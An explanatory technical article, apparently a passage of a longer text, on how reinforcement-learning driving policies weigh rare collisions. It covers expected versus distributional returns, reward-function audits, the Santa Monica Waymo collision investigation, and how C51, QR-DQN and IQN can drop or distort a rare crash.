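# Expected reward or the full distribution of outcomes: how learned driving policies weigh rare catastrophes

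## What does a learned driving policy predict about an action?

A driving policy is the rule an automated car uses to choose actions based on its observations. The observations might be camera images, or a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. The actions might be a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake, which the car chooses several times a second. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but a learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training.

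One of the main ways to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes to score better. The system usually also learns to predict how good the consequences of each available action will be. It can predict either a single number, the average score to expect, or the full range of possible results with their probabilities. For most of a drive, both kinds of prediction lead to the same action. They can lead to different actions when one option nearly always goes well but very occasionally kills someone, such as passing a parked van at full speed.

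### Training by imitation and training by reward

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving. For each recorded moment, the network proposes an action, and the training procedure adjusts the network to bring that action closer to what the human did, without assessing whether the human's action was good. The trained network will tend to slow down beside parked vans if the recorded drivers did, and to keep its speed if they kept theirs. Even when it slows down, it contains no estimate of what would have happened had it kept going.

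In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trying actions rather than being shown the right ones. It usually does this in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one. After each step it receives a number called the reward, calculated with a formula that engineers write. A typical formula might add a little for progress along the route, subtract a little for harsh braking, and subtract a lot for a collision. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A team can also combine the two methods, using imitation to get sensible driving first and reinforcement learning to improve it.

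People who slow down for a van have somehow weighed the risk. A network trained to imitate them learns to slow down too, but no one can tell from the network how much weight the risk was given. In reinforcement learning, someone has to set a collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian, and the training procedure uses that number as given.

### From reward to value

The usual notation, also used in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is s for the state or observation, a for the action, r for the reward, π for the policy and γ (gamma) for the discount factor. Each reward applies to a single step. A car that passes the van fast earns more reward at every step until somebody appears in front of it, so the reward at any one step is a poor guide to whether the car is driving well. Bista lists confusing reward with value first among several practical pitfalls.

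What the training tries to increase is the return, the total reward from now on. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying each one by γ, a number a little below 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite on a drive with no fixed end. It also determines how much weight later events get, which can matter a good deal for collisions. Suppose the car chooses an action ten times a second and a collision with a penalty of −5,000 lies three seconds, or 30 steps, ahead. With γ at 0.99, the penalty adds about −3,700 to the return, or 74% of its full size. With γ at 0.9, the same penalty adds about −210, or 4%.

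The return of an action is rarely certain in advance, because other people move and the car's sensors miss things. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and they call this the value of the action. Because this value depends on what the car does next, keeping speed in the same situation has a higher value under a policy that brakes well than under one that brakes badly.

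A network could learn these values by adding up the rewards at the end of each drive, but most methods update the estimates after every step. They use the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of whatever the policy does after that. After each step, the training procedure uses the reward and the network's value for the next action to compute a slightly better informed estimate, then moves the old estimate part of the way toward it. Suppose the old estimate is 4.0, the step brings a reward of 0.5, and the network puts the value of the next action at 5.0. With γ at 0.99, the better informed estimate is 0.5 + 4.95 = 5.45. If the procedure moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 4.145. Over many repetitions, the effect of a collision spreads back from the step in which it happens to the steps that led up to it. The network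 learns an average, because uneventful passes raise the estimate and occasional crashes lower it.

Some systems compute the value of each available action and pick the action with the highest value. Others train a separate policy network to output high-value actions, which is more convenient when the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle.

### The parked van

Suppose a car on a narrow street is approaching a parked van. The van is an occlusion, an object that blocks the car's view of part of the road or kerb, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a pedestrian will step out from behind it. If the car keeps its speed, it earns a return of +10 when nobody steps out, but if somebody does, the car hits them and the return is −5,000. If the car slows down, it loses some time and earns +4 whatever happens. All these numbers are invented for illustration, and the chance of a collision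 is surely too high for an ordinary street.

| Action | Outcome | Return | Probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Nobody steps out | +10 | 0.999 | 4.99 |
| | The car hits a pedestrian | −5,000 | 0.001 | |
| Slow down | The car passes safely, a little later | +4 | 1 | 4 |

The expected return of keeping speed is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99, and the expected return of slowing down is 4. A risk-neutral policy, which ranks actions by expected return alone, therefore keeps its speed, even though the car can hit someone only if it does so.

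Keeping speed past the van has an expected reward of 4.99, but each pass yields either +10 or −5,000. If a third action always yielded 4.99 and endangered nobody, a risk-neutral policy would be indifferent between that action and keeping speed. A network that reduces the outcomes to their mean loses the information needed to distinguish the two actions.

The example is simplified. A car that slows down can still hit someone, though at a lower speed and with less harm, and a real driver can choose from many speeds. A larger collision penalty would also reverse the ranking, so the arithmetic is not proof that the average is a bad guide.

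### What a distribution adds

The middle columns of the table show the return distribution of each of the two actions, meaning its possible returns and their probabilities. Distributional reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate this distribution and not only its mean.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the outcomes falls, so the 50% quantile is the median. The lower tail is the set of worst outcomes, which are usually improbable. For keeping speed, the median return and the 1% quantile are both +10, because the collision occupies only the worst thousandth of the distribution. Someone who inspected the outcomes one percentage point at a time would find nothing wrong with the action. A network that learns distributions therefore has to learn the lower tail in enough detail to include the catastrophe. To choose an action, the car also needs a risk measure,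 which is a rule for ranking whole distributions.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what will happen. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as whether a pedestrian hidden behind a van steps out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. Whether anyone is behind the van is already a fact, but for the car it counts as aleatoric, because no amount of training would let the car see through the van.

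The example gives the probability of a collision as 0.001, but a real network has to estimate it from experience. If the true probability is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand passes will include no collision. A network trained on a thousand collision-free passes could predict a return distribution with no lower tail, and no one could tell from that distribution alone how little evidence it was based on.

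### A collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She then crossed the road quickly through the gap between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi, which was empty, was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

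Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its own modelling that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo's figure of under 6 mph is unconfirmed for now, as the NTSB has published no impact speed.

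On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" before the girl appeared, given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes a street at drop-off time with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, one of which the girl ran out from behind. The safety board's later account instead puts the SUV that hid her in the queue for the stop sign.

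Waymo's comparison with a human cannot settle that if it came from NIEON, the company's usual model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts, the Waymo system prevented 12 collisions and the modelled human prevented 10. The paper distinguishes staying out of a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. NIEON measures only the second, because the modelled human starts in the situation that the automated car's earlier driving created. Waymo did not say which model produced the 14 mph figure. If it was NIEON, as seems likely, the modelled human was also going 17 mph when the girl came out.

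A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would therefore stop a car that began at 15 mph, with a little room to spare. This calculation does not reconstruct the crash, since a slower car would have been at a different point on the road when the girl emerged, and the reported speeds are approximate.

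Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, addressed the same point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route, and so would never have needed the emergency stop. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objected more generally to companies calling a crash unavoidable based on the last second before it. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference model, ReD, which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The company's announcement gives no ReD result for Santa Monica.

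The investigation appears to still be open. A November Reuters report on a separate inquiry, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions the Santa Monica case but gives no outcome, and the safety board has yet to determine a probable cause. The Santa Monica street resembles the parked-van example only in that a vehicle blocks the view and the car must choose a speed before anyone is visible. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decision-making that led to the collision, and the public copy of Waymo's reply shows no answer. Nothing public shows how the car valued its options that morning, or that its training objective contributed to the crash.

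## How does expected reward weigh a pedestrian who rarely steps out?

In the parked-van example, the expected return is 4.99 for keeping speed and 4 for slowing down. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate these values, but a network has to learn them from experience, and nobody steps out in 999 of every 1,000 passes.

### What one crash does to a value estimate

Most value networks learn through the step-by-step Bellman update, which researchers call temporal-difference learning. In symbols:

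δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + ηδ

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, δ (delta) is the prediction error, and η (eta), the learning rate, is the share of the error that each update corrects. A crash ends the drive, so there is no next value to add, and the error is the penalty minus the old value.

Suppose for simplicity that a whole pass counts as one step, that the value of keeping speed is +10 after a long run of uneventful passes, and that η is 0.1. The first crash produces an error of −5,010 and lowers the value to −491. Each uneventful pass afterwards moves it a tenth of the way back toward +10. After 42 of them it is above +4, and keeping speed again has the higher value. This recovery happens only if the car keeps trying an action with a very low value, which training procedures usually arrange by making some choices at random. The value is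 therefore near +10 most of the time, drops far below zero after a crash, and is rarely near 4.99.

A smaller learning rate makes the value steadier. With η at 0.001, a crash lowers the value by only about 5 points, but the value still typically differs from 4.99 by about 3.5 points, which is more than the 0.99 gap between the two actions. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 would require an η of about 0.00002, roughly equivalent to averaging over the last 100,000 passes.

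A value network uses the same weights for many situations, so a crash beside one van also lowers the values it predicts beside other vans. This helps if the streets are alike. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of δ². The mean of a set of outcomes is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the network learns the expected return. If training minimized the average absolute error instead, the network would learn the median return of +10, which the collision does not change.

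### Adjusting the policy directly

Many systems adjust the policy itself, which then outputs a probability for each action. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use a method of this kind, called policy gradient, for merging in traffic. The car completes a drive. For every action it took, the procedure works out how the weights would have to change to make that action more probable, and it multiplies the sum of those changes by the return of the drive:

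estimated gradient = R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the return of the whole drive, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more probable in state s. A high return makes the actions of that drive more probable, and a very negative one makes them much less probable. A single drive gives a poor estimate of the gradient of the expected return, but the average over many drives approaches the true value.

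The policy gradient has an advantage in traffic because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, it stays correct without the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The Bellman equation requires that assumption, and other road users break it. For example, a child who ran behind a van two seconds ago matters a great deal, even if the car's current observation shows only the van.

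Expected reward does not make the rare crash any easier to learn from. Suppose a policy keeps speed past the van half the time, and a single adjustable number sets those odds. Each uneventful fast pass moves the number by +5 (toward keeping speed), each slow pass by −2, and a crash by −2,500, all multiplied by a small step size. The average move is about +0.25, so in the long run the policy learns to keep speed, as a risk-neutral policy should. But the moves have a standard deviation of 56, so estimating the average move with a standard error half its size would take about 200,000 passes.

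The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from R before multiplying. This often reduces the noise considerably without changing the average move. Beside the van, a baseline of 4.5 shrinks the uneventful moves to +2.75 and +0.25, but a crash still moves the number by about −2,500, and the standard deviation stays at 56. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that the best baseline must be estimated from the same noisy returns.

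### Probability times penalty

Whichever method the team uses, the crash enters the expected return only as its probability times its penalty. Write p for the probability of a collision and L for the size of the penalty. Keeping speed then has the higher expected return as long as

p × (L + 10) < 6

where 6 is what the car gains by not slowing down. With p at 0.001, the choice flips once the penalty exceeds 5,990. With the penalty at 5,000, it flips once p exceeds about 0.0012. The example sits close to both thresholds, so a risk-neutral car would slow down if pedestrians stepped out a fifth more often, or if its designers had chosen a penalty a fifth larger.

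A penalty of 50,000 with a collision probability of one in 10,000 gives an expected return of 4.999, almost the same as before. If the probability is one in a million, the penalty has to reach nearly six million before the car slows down. So whether a penalty of 5,000 is large or small depends on how likely a collision is. The penalty sets an exchange rate in which the loss from one collision equals the gain from 835 fast passes. Designers who pick 5,000 because it looks severe have chosen that rate even if they never calculate it.

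### An audit of published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin calculated such exchange rates for other researchers' published reward functions. The paper came out in April 2021, and a March 2022 revision changed some of the figures. The team surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, step length and stopping rules, so the team wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for details.

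A simple test, possible for nine of the ten reward functions, compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine give the higher return to the car that crashes, though nearly everyone would prefer the parked one. One of the seven came from a racing game, so it shouldn't be judged by road-safety standards. The table shows five of the nine, with undiscounted returns.

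| Driving task | Reward for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated roundabout | −10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original CARLA simulator paper | −0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, CIRL | −100 for a vehicle or pedestrian | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection | −10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, LeTS-Drive | about −2,300 at walking pace | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

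CIRL, a 2018 system, adds the car's speed in km/h to its reward ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car gains 120 points in two tenths of a second, which is more than it loses for hitting a pedestrian.

In every row, arriving safely still has a higher return than crashing, because a crash ends the drive and the car loses the reward it would have collected on the rest of the route. This loss adds to the crash penalty, but it shrinks as the car nears its destination, and it doesn't depend on how much harm the crash does.

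One of the seven comes from a 2019 distributional method for highway driving. Knox and colleagues list its rewards as −10 for a collision and +0.5 for each overtake, and they estimate a return of about 674 for the drive that crashes halfway, compared with zero for not driving. Even if a network predicted every possible return of that task perfectly, the drive that crashes would still rank above staying parked.

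For the two reward functions that passed the first test, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes each one tolerates. Let G be the return of a drive and q the share of trips that end safely, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The break-even point is the q at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = q × G(complete) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

For the intersection task, this is −1 = 0.8q − 10.1(1 − q), which gives q = 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. To convert this crash rate into a distance per collision, they take the number of complete trips per crash, q/(1 − q), add half a trip for the one that ended early, and multiply by the trip length. Trips of about 20 metres give one collision per 0.11 km.

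The research behind that reward function was about intersections where something blocks the car's view. The calculation uses the version with a clear view, in which the car has 20 seconds to cross. With a blocked view it has 60 seconds, so a car that stays put loses 3 points instead of 1. Crossing then has a higher expected reward than staying put even if up to about 35% of crossings end in a crash. This higher threshold results from the longer time limit, not from anyone's decision that a blocked view should justify more risk.

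The crowd task has the strictest reward function of the nine, with a break-even point of one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71, apparently in error, since its own formula gives −2,342 and only that value leads to 1.02 km.) Even this reward function would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, based on Knox and colleagues' estimate of that group's crash rate.

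One reasonable defence of small penalties is that large ones can keep a car from learning to drive. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, so if the penalty for crashing is large, it does best by staying parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or gradually raising the penalty during training until it reflects the risk people would accept. Neither was common practice in the papers they examined. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards said they had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way works for training but does not necessarily reflect how bad a collision is.

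The audit covers a small set of research projects from 2017 to 2020, nearly all of them in simulation, and it doesn't show what rewards robotaxi companies use. No later publication seems to have repeated the break-even calculation for newer reward functions. The closest is *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), which sorts the terms of published driving rewards into categories and calls for a framework to validate them. It cites a dozen designs that apply one fixed penalty to every collision, so a low-speed scrape receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

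If the collision penalty is fixed, braking in the parked van example does not increase the reward once a collision is unavoidable. If the reward also penalizes harsh braking, braking harshly reduces it. Slowing from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl in Santa Monica would not have increased such a reward. Some designs, including the crowd task, avoid this by making the penalty grow with the square of the impact speed.

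### The penalty that real safety would need

Increasing the published penalties, if they are too small, creates a different problem, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued in 2016. In their example, a drive that involves a manoeuvre such as overtaking has a return between −1 and 1 if there is no accident and −r if there is one, where r is the size of the accident penalty, not the reward for one step. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by pr. When pr is far below 1, a reckless policy can gain more from completing extra overtakings than it loses through accidents. To keep the probability of an accident below p, designers must therefore make r much larger than 1/p. They suggest 10⁻⁹ for p, which means a penalty of much more than a billion.

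A penalty of that size makes the returns extremely variable. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An accident lies a distance of about r from the mean and happens with probability p, so it contributes about p·r². Their exact result is a lower bound:

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

With p at 10⁻⁹ and r at one billion, the variance is about a billion and the standard deviation about 32,000, while ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. Since r has to be much larger than 1/p, the actual standard deviation would be larger. A penalty of ten billion, for example, raises it to about 316,000. The training procedure has to detect improvements of a fraction of a point despite this variation.

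If accidents occur only at their natural rate, the car must also complete 1/p drives, on average, before it has a single accident to learn from, and no statistical technique can remove that limit. The merging manoeuvre in the paper takes about 25 seconds and covers 400 metres. At one accident per billion drives, the car would need nearly 800 years of driving, or about 250 million miles, on average, to have one accident.

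The rule that r must far exceed 1/p depends on the scale on which the authors measure ordinary driving, where a risky manoeuvre can gain about a point. The penalty needed depends on how much the car gains by taking the risk. Beside the van it gains 6 points, and the break-even penalty is about 6/p. If keeping speed gained only 0.06 points, a penalty of about 50 would be enough at a collision probability of 0.001. The argument is therefore strongest where caution sacrifices a lot of reward, as in heavy traffic, and much weaker where slowing down delays the car by only a second or two.

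The sample bound also describes a policy that is already very safe. An untrained policy crashes often, so it produces plenty of evidence. Each time it becomes ten times safer, it needs ten times as many drives to have the same number of accidents, so the hard part is going from fairly safe to extremely safe. A simulator can avoid the bound by making pedestrians step out far more often than they do on real streets, but this introduces other problems.

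Another way to get more frequent feedback is to penalise near misses. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of danger such as time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed course. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the network has more to learn from. But training then optimises a proxy for safety, and the car cannot calculate a time to collision for a pedestrian still hidden behind the van.

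Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that learning should handle comfort and strategy, while fixed limits outside the learned part should handle safety. The statistics hold for any system that learns average reward from naturally occurring accidents, whether or not this division works.

### How many times the car has to pass the van

The parked-van example is far milder than one accident in a billion drives, and the problem is already severe. The return of keeping speed has a standard deviation of about 158, and the two actions differ by 0.99. To separate their means by two standard errors, the car would have to keep its speed past about 100,000 vans:

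n = (2 × 158 / 0.99)² ≈ 100,000

It would hit about 100 pedestrians along the way.

With only 1,000 passes, the average return depends almost entirely on how many collisions happen to occur. There is a 37% chance of no collisions, which gives an average of +10, and a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives the correct average of 4.99. In the remaining 26% of cases, there are two or more collisions and the average is below zero. If many teams each trained on 1,000 passes with the same reward function on the same street, about a quarter would therefore end up with a car that slows down, and the rest with one that keeps its speed.

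If the penalty is raised to 6,500, keeping speed is worth 3.49 and slowing down is the better choice. But the 37% of teams who saw no collision still get an average of +10 for keeping speed, so their cars don't slow down. Even a penalty of a million would not change that, because the penalty only affects the average if the data include a collision.

### How rare crashes are on real roads

Official statistics give an idea of the probabilities a deployed car would have to learn. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts about 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3,294 billion vehicle miles. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit organisation, estimates 13.1 million crashes, including the many minor ones that never reach the police.

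Deaths are much rarer and have become rarer still. NHTSA put the rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, and its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. First-half rates may run a little low, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths in 2025.

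| Event in the United States | Period | Vehicle miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, including unreported ones | 2024 | about 250,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 2024 | about 530,000 |
| Pedestrian injured | 2024 | about 46 million |
| Traffic death of any kind | First half of 2026 | about 98 million |
| Pedestrian killed | 2025 | about 495 million |

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles (480,000 km). The strictest reward function in the audit breaks even at one collision per 1.02 km. That is several hundred thousand times as often, though the comparison is rough because the reward function's task takes place at walking pace in a crowd. The target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is far stricter, at one accident per billion merges. If each merge covers 400 metres, that is one accident per 250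 million miles, which would make accidents of any kind rarer than deaths are today.

We can use the same statistics to guess a more realistic probability for the van. In 2024, drivers killed or injured a pedestrian about once every 42 million miles. If a car passed ten parked vehicles per mile, and all of those pedestrians had stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, the probability per pass would be about one in 420 million. On the example's scale, the break-even penalty would be about 2.5 billion, and telling apart two actions that differ by one point would take about 60 billion passes, or six billion miles.

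That guess could be wrong by a large factor. Most of those pedestrians did not step out from behind a parked vehicle, which makes the estimate too high. But the mileage includes motorways, where almost nobody walks, which makes it too low. The statistics also describe human drivers, many of whom slow down for vans, so a car that never slowed down would hit people more often. Even if the true probability were a thousand times higher, the car would need about 60 million passes to learn from its own experience which of the two actions has the higher average.

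## How is a full distribution of outcomes learned?

A network that learns return distributions trains on the same experience as one that learns averages, with equally few collisions, but it can represent a crash as a separate outcome. Storing an arbitrary distribution exactly would take infinitely many numbers, so every practical method stores an approximation. The usual starting points are still C51, QR-DQN and IQN, three methods from 2017 and 2018, and each can lose or distort a rare crash in a different way.

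### Updating a whole distribution

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built C51 on a version of the Bellman equation for whole distributions:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in situation s, and its mean is Q(s, a). The next reward, situation and action are in capitals because they depend partly on chance. The D on the equals sign stands for "in distribution", which means that both sides have the same possible values with the same probabilities.

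To apply the equation, the training procedure takes the distribution of returns that the network predicts for the next situation and action. It multiplies every return by γ, which squeezes the distribution toward zero, and adds the reward, which shifts it. The same action can lead to different situations, so the new distribution is a mixture of the distributions for those situations, weighted by how often the action leads to each one.

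In the earlier example, an ordinary Bellman update with γ at 0.99 combined a reward of 0.5 and a next action worth 5.0 into an estimate of 5.45. Suppose the 5.0 is the mean of a +10 return with probability 0.999 and a crash with a return of −4,990 and probability 0.001. The distributional update changes these returns to +10.4 and −4,939.6 and keeps their probabilities. The mean is again 5.45, but the crash remains a separate outcome.

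Repeating the update brings the predictions closer to the truth, provided the policy stays fixed and the network can store any distribution. Bellemare and colleagues proved this using Wasserstein distances. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average gap between two distributions' quantiles, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest gap. If the network predicts that keeping speed past the van always returns +10, its prediction differs from the true distribution by 5,010 points over the worst thousandth of outcomes and matches it everywhere else. The 1-Wasserstein distance is then 5.01, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 5,010. Each exact update multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance across all situations and actions by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, about 460 updates reduce it to 1% of its original size or less.

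The guarantee fails when the policy changes during training, as it does while the car is learning to drive. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the averages still converge, but the distributions may not. Suppose the car can choose between keeping speed, which returns 4.99 on average, and another action that always returns 4.99. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the policy from one action to the other. With each switch, the distribution predicted for the preceding step gains or loses a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, while its average stays the same.

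### Fixed bins: C51

C51 represents a fixed range of returns with 51 evenly spaced values, or bins, and its network outputs a probability for each bin for each action. In the original experiments on Atari video games, the range was −10 to +10, so the bins were 0.4 apart.

After each step, the training procedure uses the Bellman equation to shift and shrink the bins of the next distribution. The resulting values rarely match the original bins exactly, so the procedure moves any value outside the range to the nearest end and splits the probability of every other value between its two neighbouring bins. For example, a value of 5.45 between bins at 5.2 and 5.6 gives 37.5% of its probability to the lower bin and 62.5% to the higher one, which preserves the mean. The procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between its predicted probabilities and these targets, much like training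 a classifier to predict which bin the return will fall into.

Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities of the bins, not on how bad the returns in them are, so an error that barely raises the training loss can have a large effect on the decision. If the network gives the crash bin a probability of 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.001, the average loss rises by only about 0.0014, but the implied mean return of keeping speed rises from 4.99 to 9.50.

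The splitting step also means that C51 doesn't minimise the Wasserstein distance. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that, for a fixed policy, the update with bins does contract in the Cramér distance. This is the square root of the integral, over all returns, of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. The true distribution of keeping speed is about 0.07 from "always +10", while two certain returns that differ by a hundredth of a point are 0.1 apart. By this measure, leaving out the pedestrian is a smaller error than getting a certain return wrong by a hundredth of a point.

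### Fixed quantiles: QR-DQN

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. C51 fixes the returns and learns their probabilities, while QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, the network outputs N returns, each carrying a probability of 1/N. The i-th one estimates the quantile at level

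τᵢ = (2i − 1) / (2N)

which is the middle of the i-th of N equal slices of the distribution. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Since the returns can move freely, nobody has to choose a range beforehand.

Each output learns its quantile through a lopsided loss. Let u be the target return minus the predicted one. The loss is

ρ(u) = u × (τ − 1) if u is negative, and u × τ otherwise

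For the 10% quantile, a target one point below the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and a target one point above it adds 0.1. Training therefore moves the prediction to the value with 10% of the targets below it and 90% above. At each step, the training procedure picks the next action with the highest mean, uses the Bellman equation to turn each of that action's N quantiles into a target, and compares every prediction with every target.

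Dabney and colleagues proved that the exact distributional update followed by this quantile approximation contracts in the ∞-Wasserstein distance for a fixed policy. Their proof covers the idealised calculation, but a real system learns from one sampled step at a time. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved that the sampled version also converges with probability 1 when a separate set of quantiles is stored for every situation. There may be several results it can converge to, and none of them need be the true distribution.

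### Sampled quantiles: IQN

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network, or IQN, which takes the quantile level τ as an extra input. It can therefore estimate the quantile at any level between 0 and 1, rather than only at a fixed list of levels. The network encodes τ as 64 cosine waves of increasing frequency, combines them with features of the observation, and outputs that quantile of the return for each action. Each training step draws random levels for the current action and for the next one, and applies the quantile loss to every pair. On six Atari games, eight draws of each were enough for most of the long-term benefit.

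To choose an action, the system again draws levels (32 in the published experiments) and averages the returns at those levels. In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) used IQN to train a driving agent for intersections with a blocked view. They chose it partly because changing how the levels are drawn makes the same network more or less cautious.

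IQN's precision depends on the network and the amount of training, and no longer on a chosen number of quantiles. Dabney and colleagues left open whether the proof for fixed quantiles extends to IQN.

### How a collision drops out

In the Atari experiments, QR-DQN used 200 quantiles, so the lowest level is 1/400, or 0.0025. Beside the van, the collision occupies only the worst 0.001 of the distribution, so the return is +10 at the 0.0025 level and at every higher level. A perfectly trained network would output +10 for all 200 quantiles, which implies a mean of 10, but the true mean is 4.99.

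More data would not help, because the quantiles that leave out the collision already minimize the loss. A larger penalty would not help either, because a quantile depends on how often an outcome occurs, not how bad it is. Even with a penalty of 6,500, which makes slowing down the better choice, the 200 quantiles still average 10. No risk measure can recover a collision that is missing from the distribution it is applied to.

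The table shows what happens with other numbers of quantiles, and with bins. Slowing down is worth 4 in every case.

| How the network stores the distribution | What it stores for keeping speed | Implied mean | Action with the higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | −5,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise +10 | 4.99 | Keep speed |
| 200 quantiles | 200 at +10 | 10 | Keep speed |
| 501 quantiles | 1 at −5,000 and 500 at +10 | 0 | Slow down |
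| 1,000 quantiles | 1 at −5,000 and 999 at +10 | 4.99 | Keep speed |
| 1,501 quantiles | 2 at −5,000 and 1,499 at +10 | 3.32 | Slow down |
| Bins from −5,000 to 10 | −5,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise +10 | 4.99 | Keep speed |
| Bins from −1,000 to 10 | −1,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise +10 | 8.99 | Keep speed |

With 501 quantiles, the lowest level drops just below 0.001, and the lowest quantile now represents the collision. But each quantile has a probability of 1/501, so the network assigns the crash about twice its true probability. From 501 to 1,499 quantiles, exactly one quantile is at −5,000, and the implied mean is 10 − 5,010/N. A car with 800 quantiles would slow down for the van and a car with 900 would keep its speed, although both had learned perfectly from the same street. At exactly 500 quantiles, the lowest level equals the probability of a collision. Any value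 from −5,000 to +10 then minimises the loss for the lowest quantile, which is one way the several end points described by Rowland and colleagues can arise.

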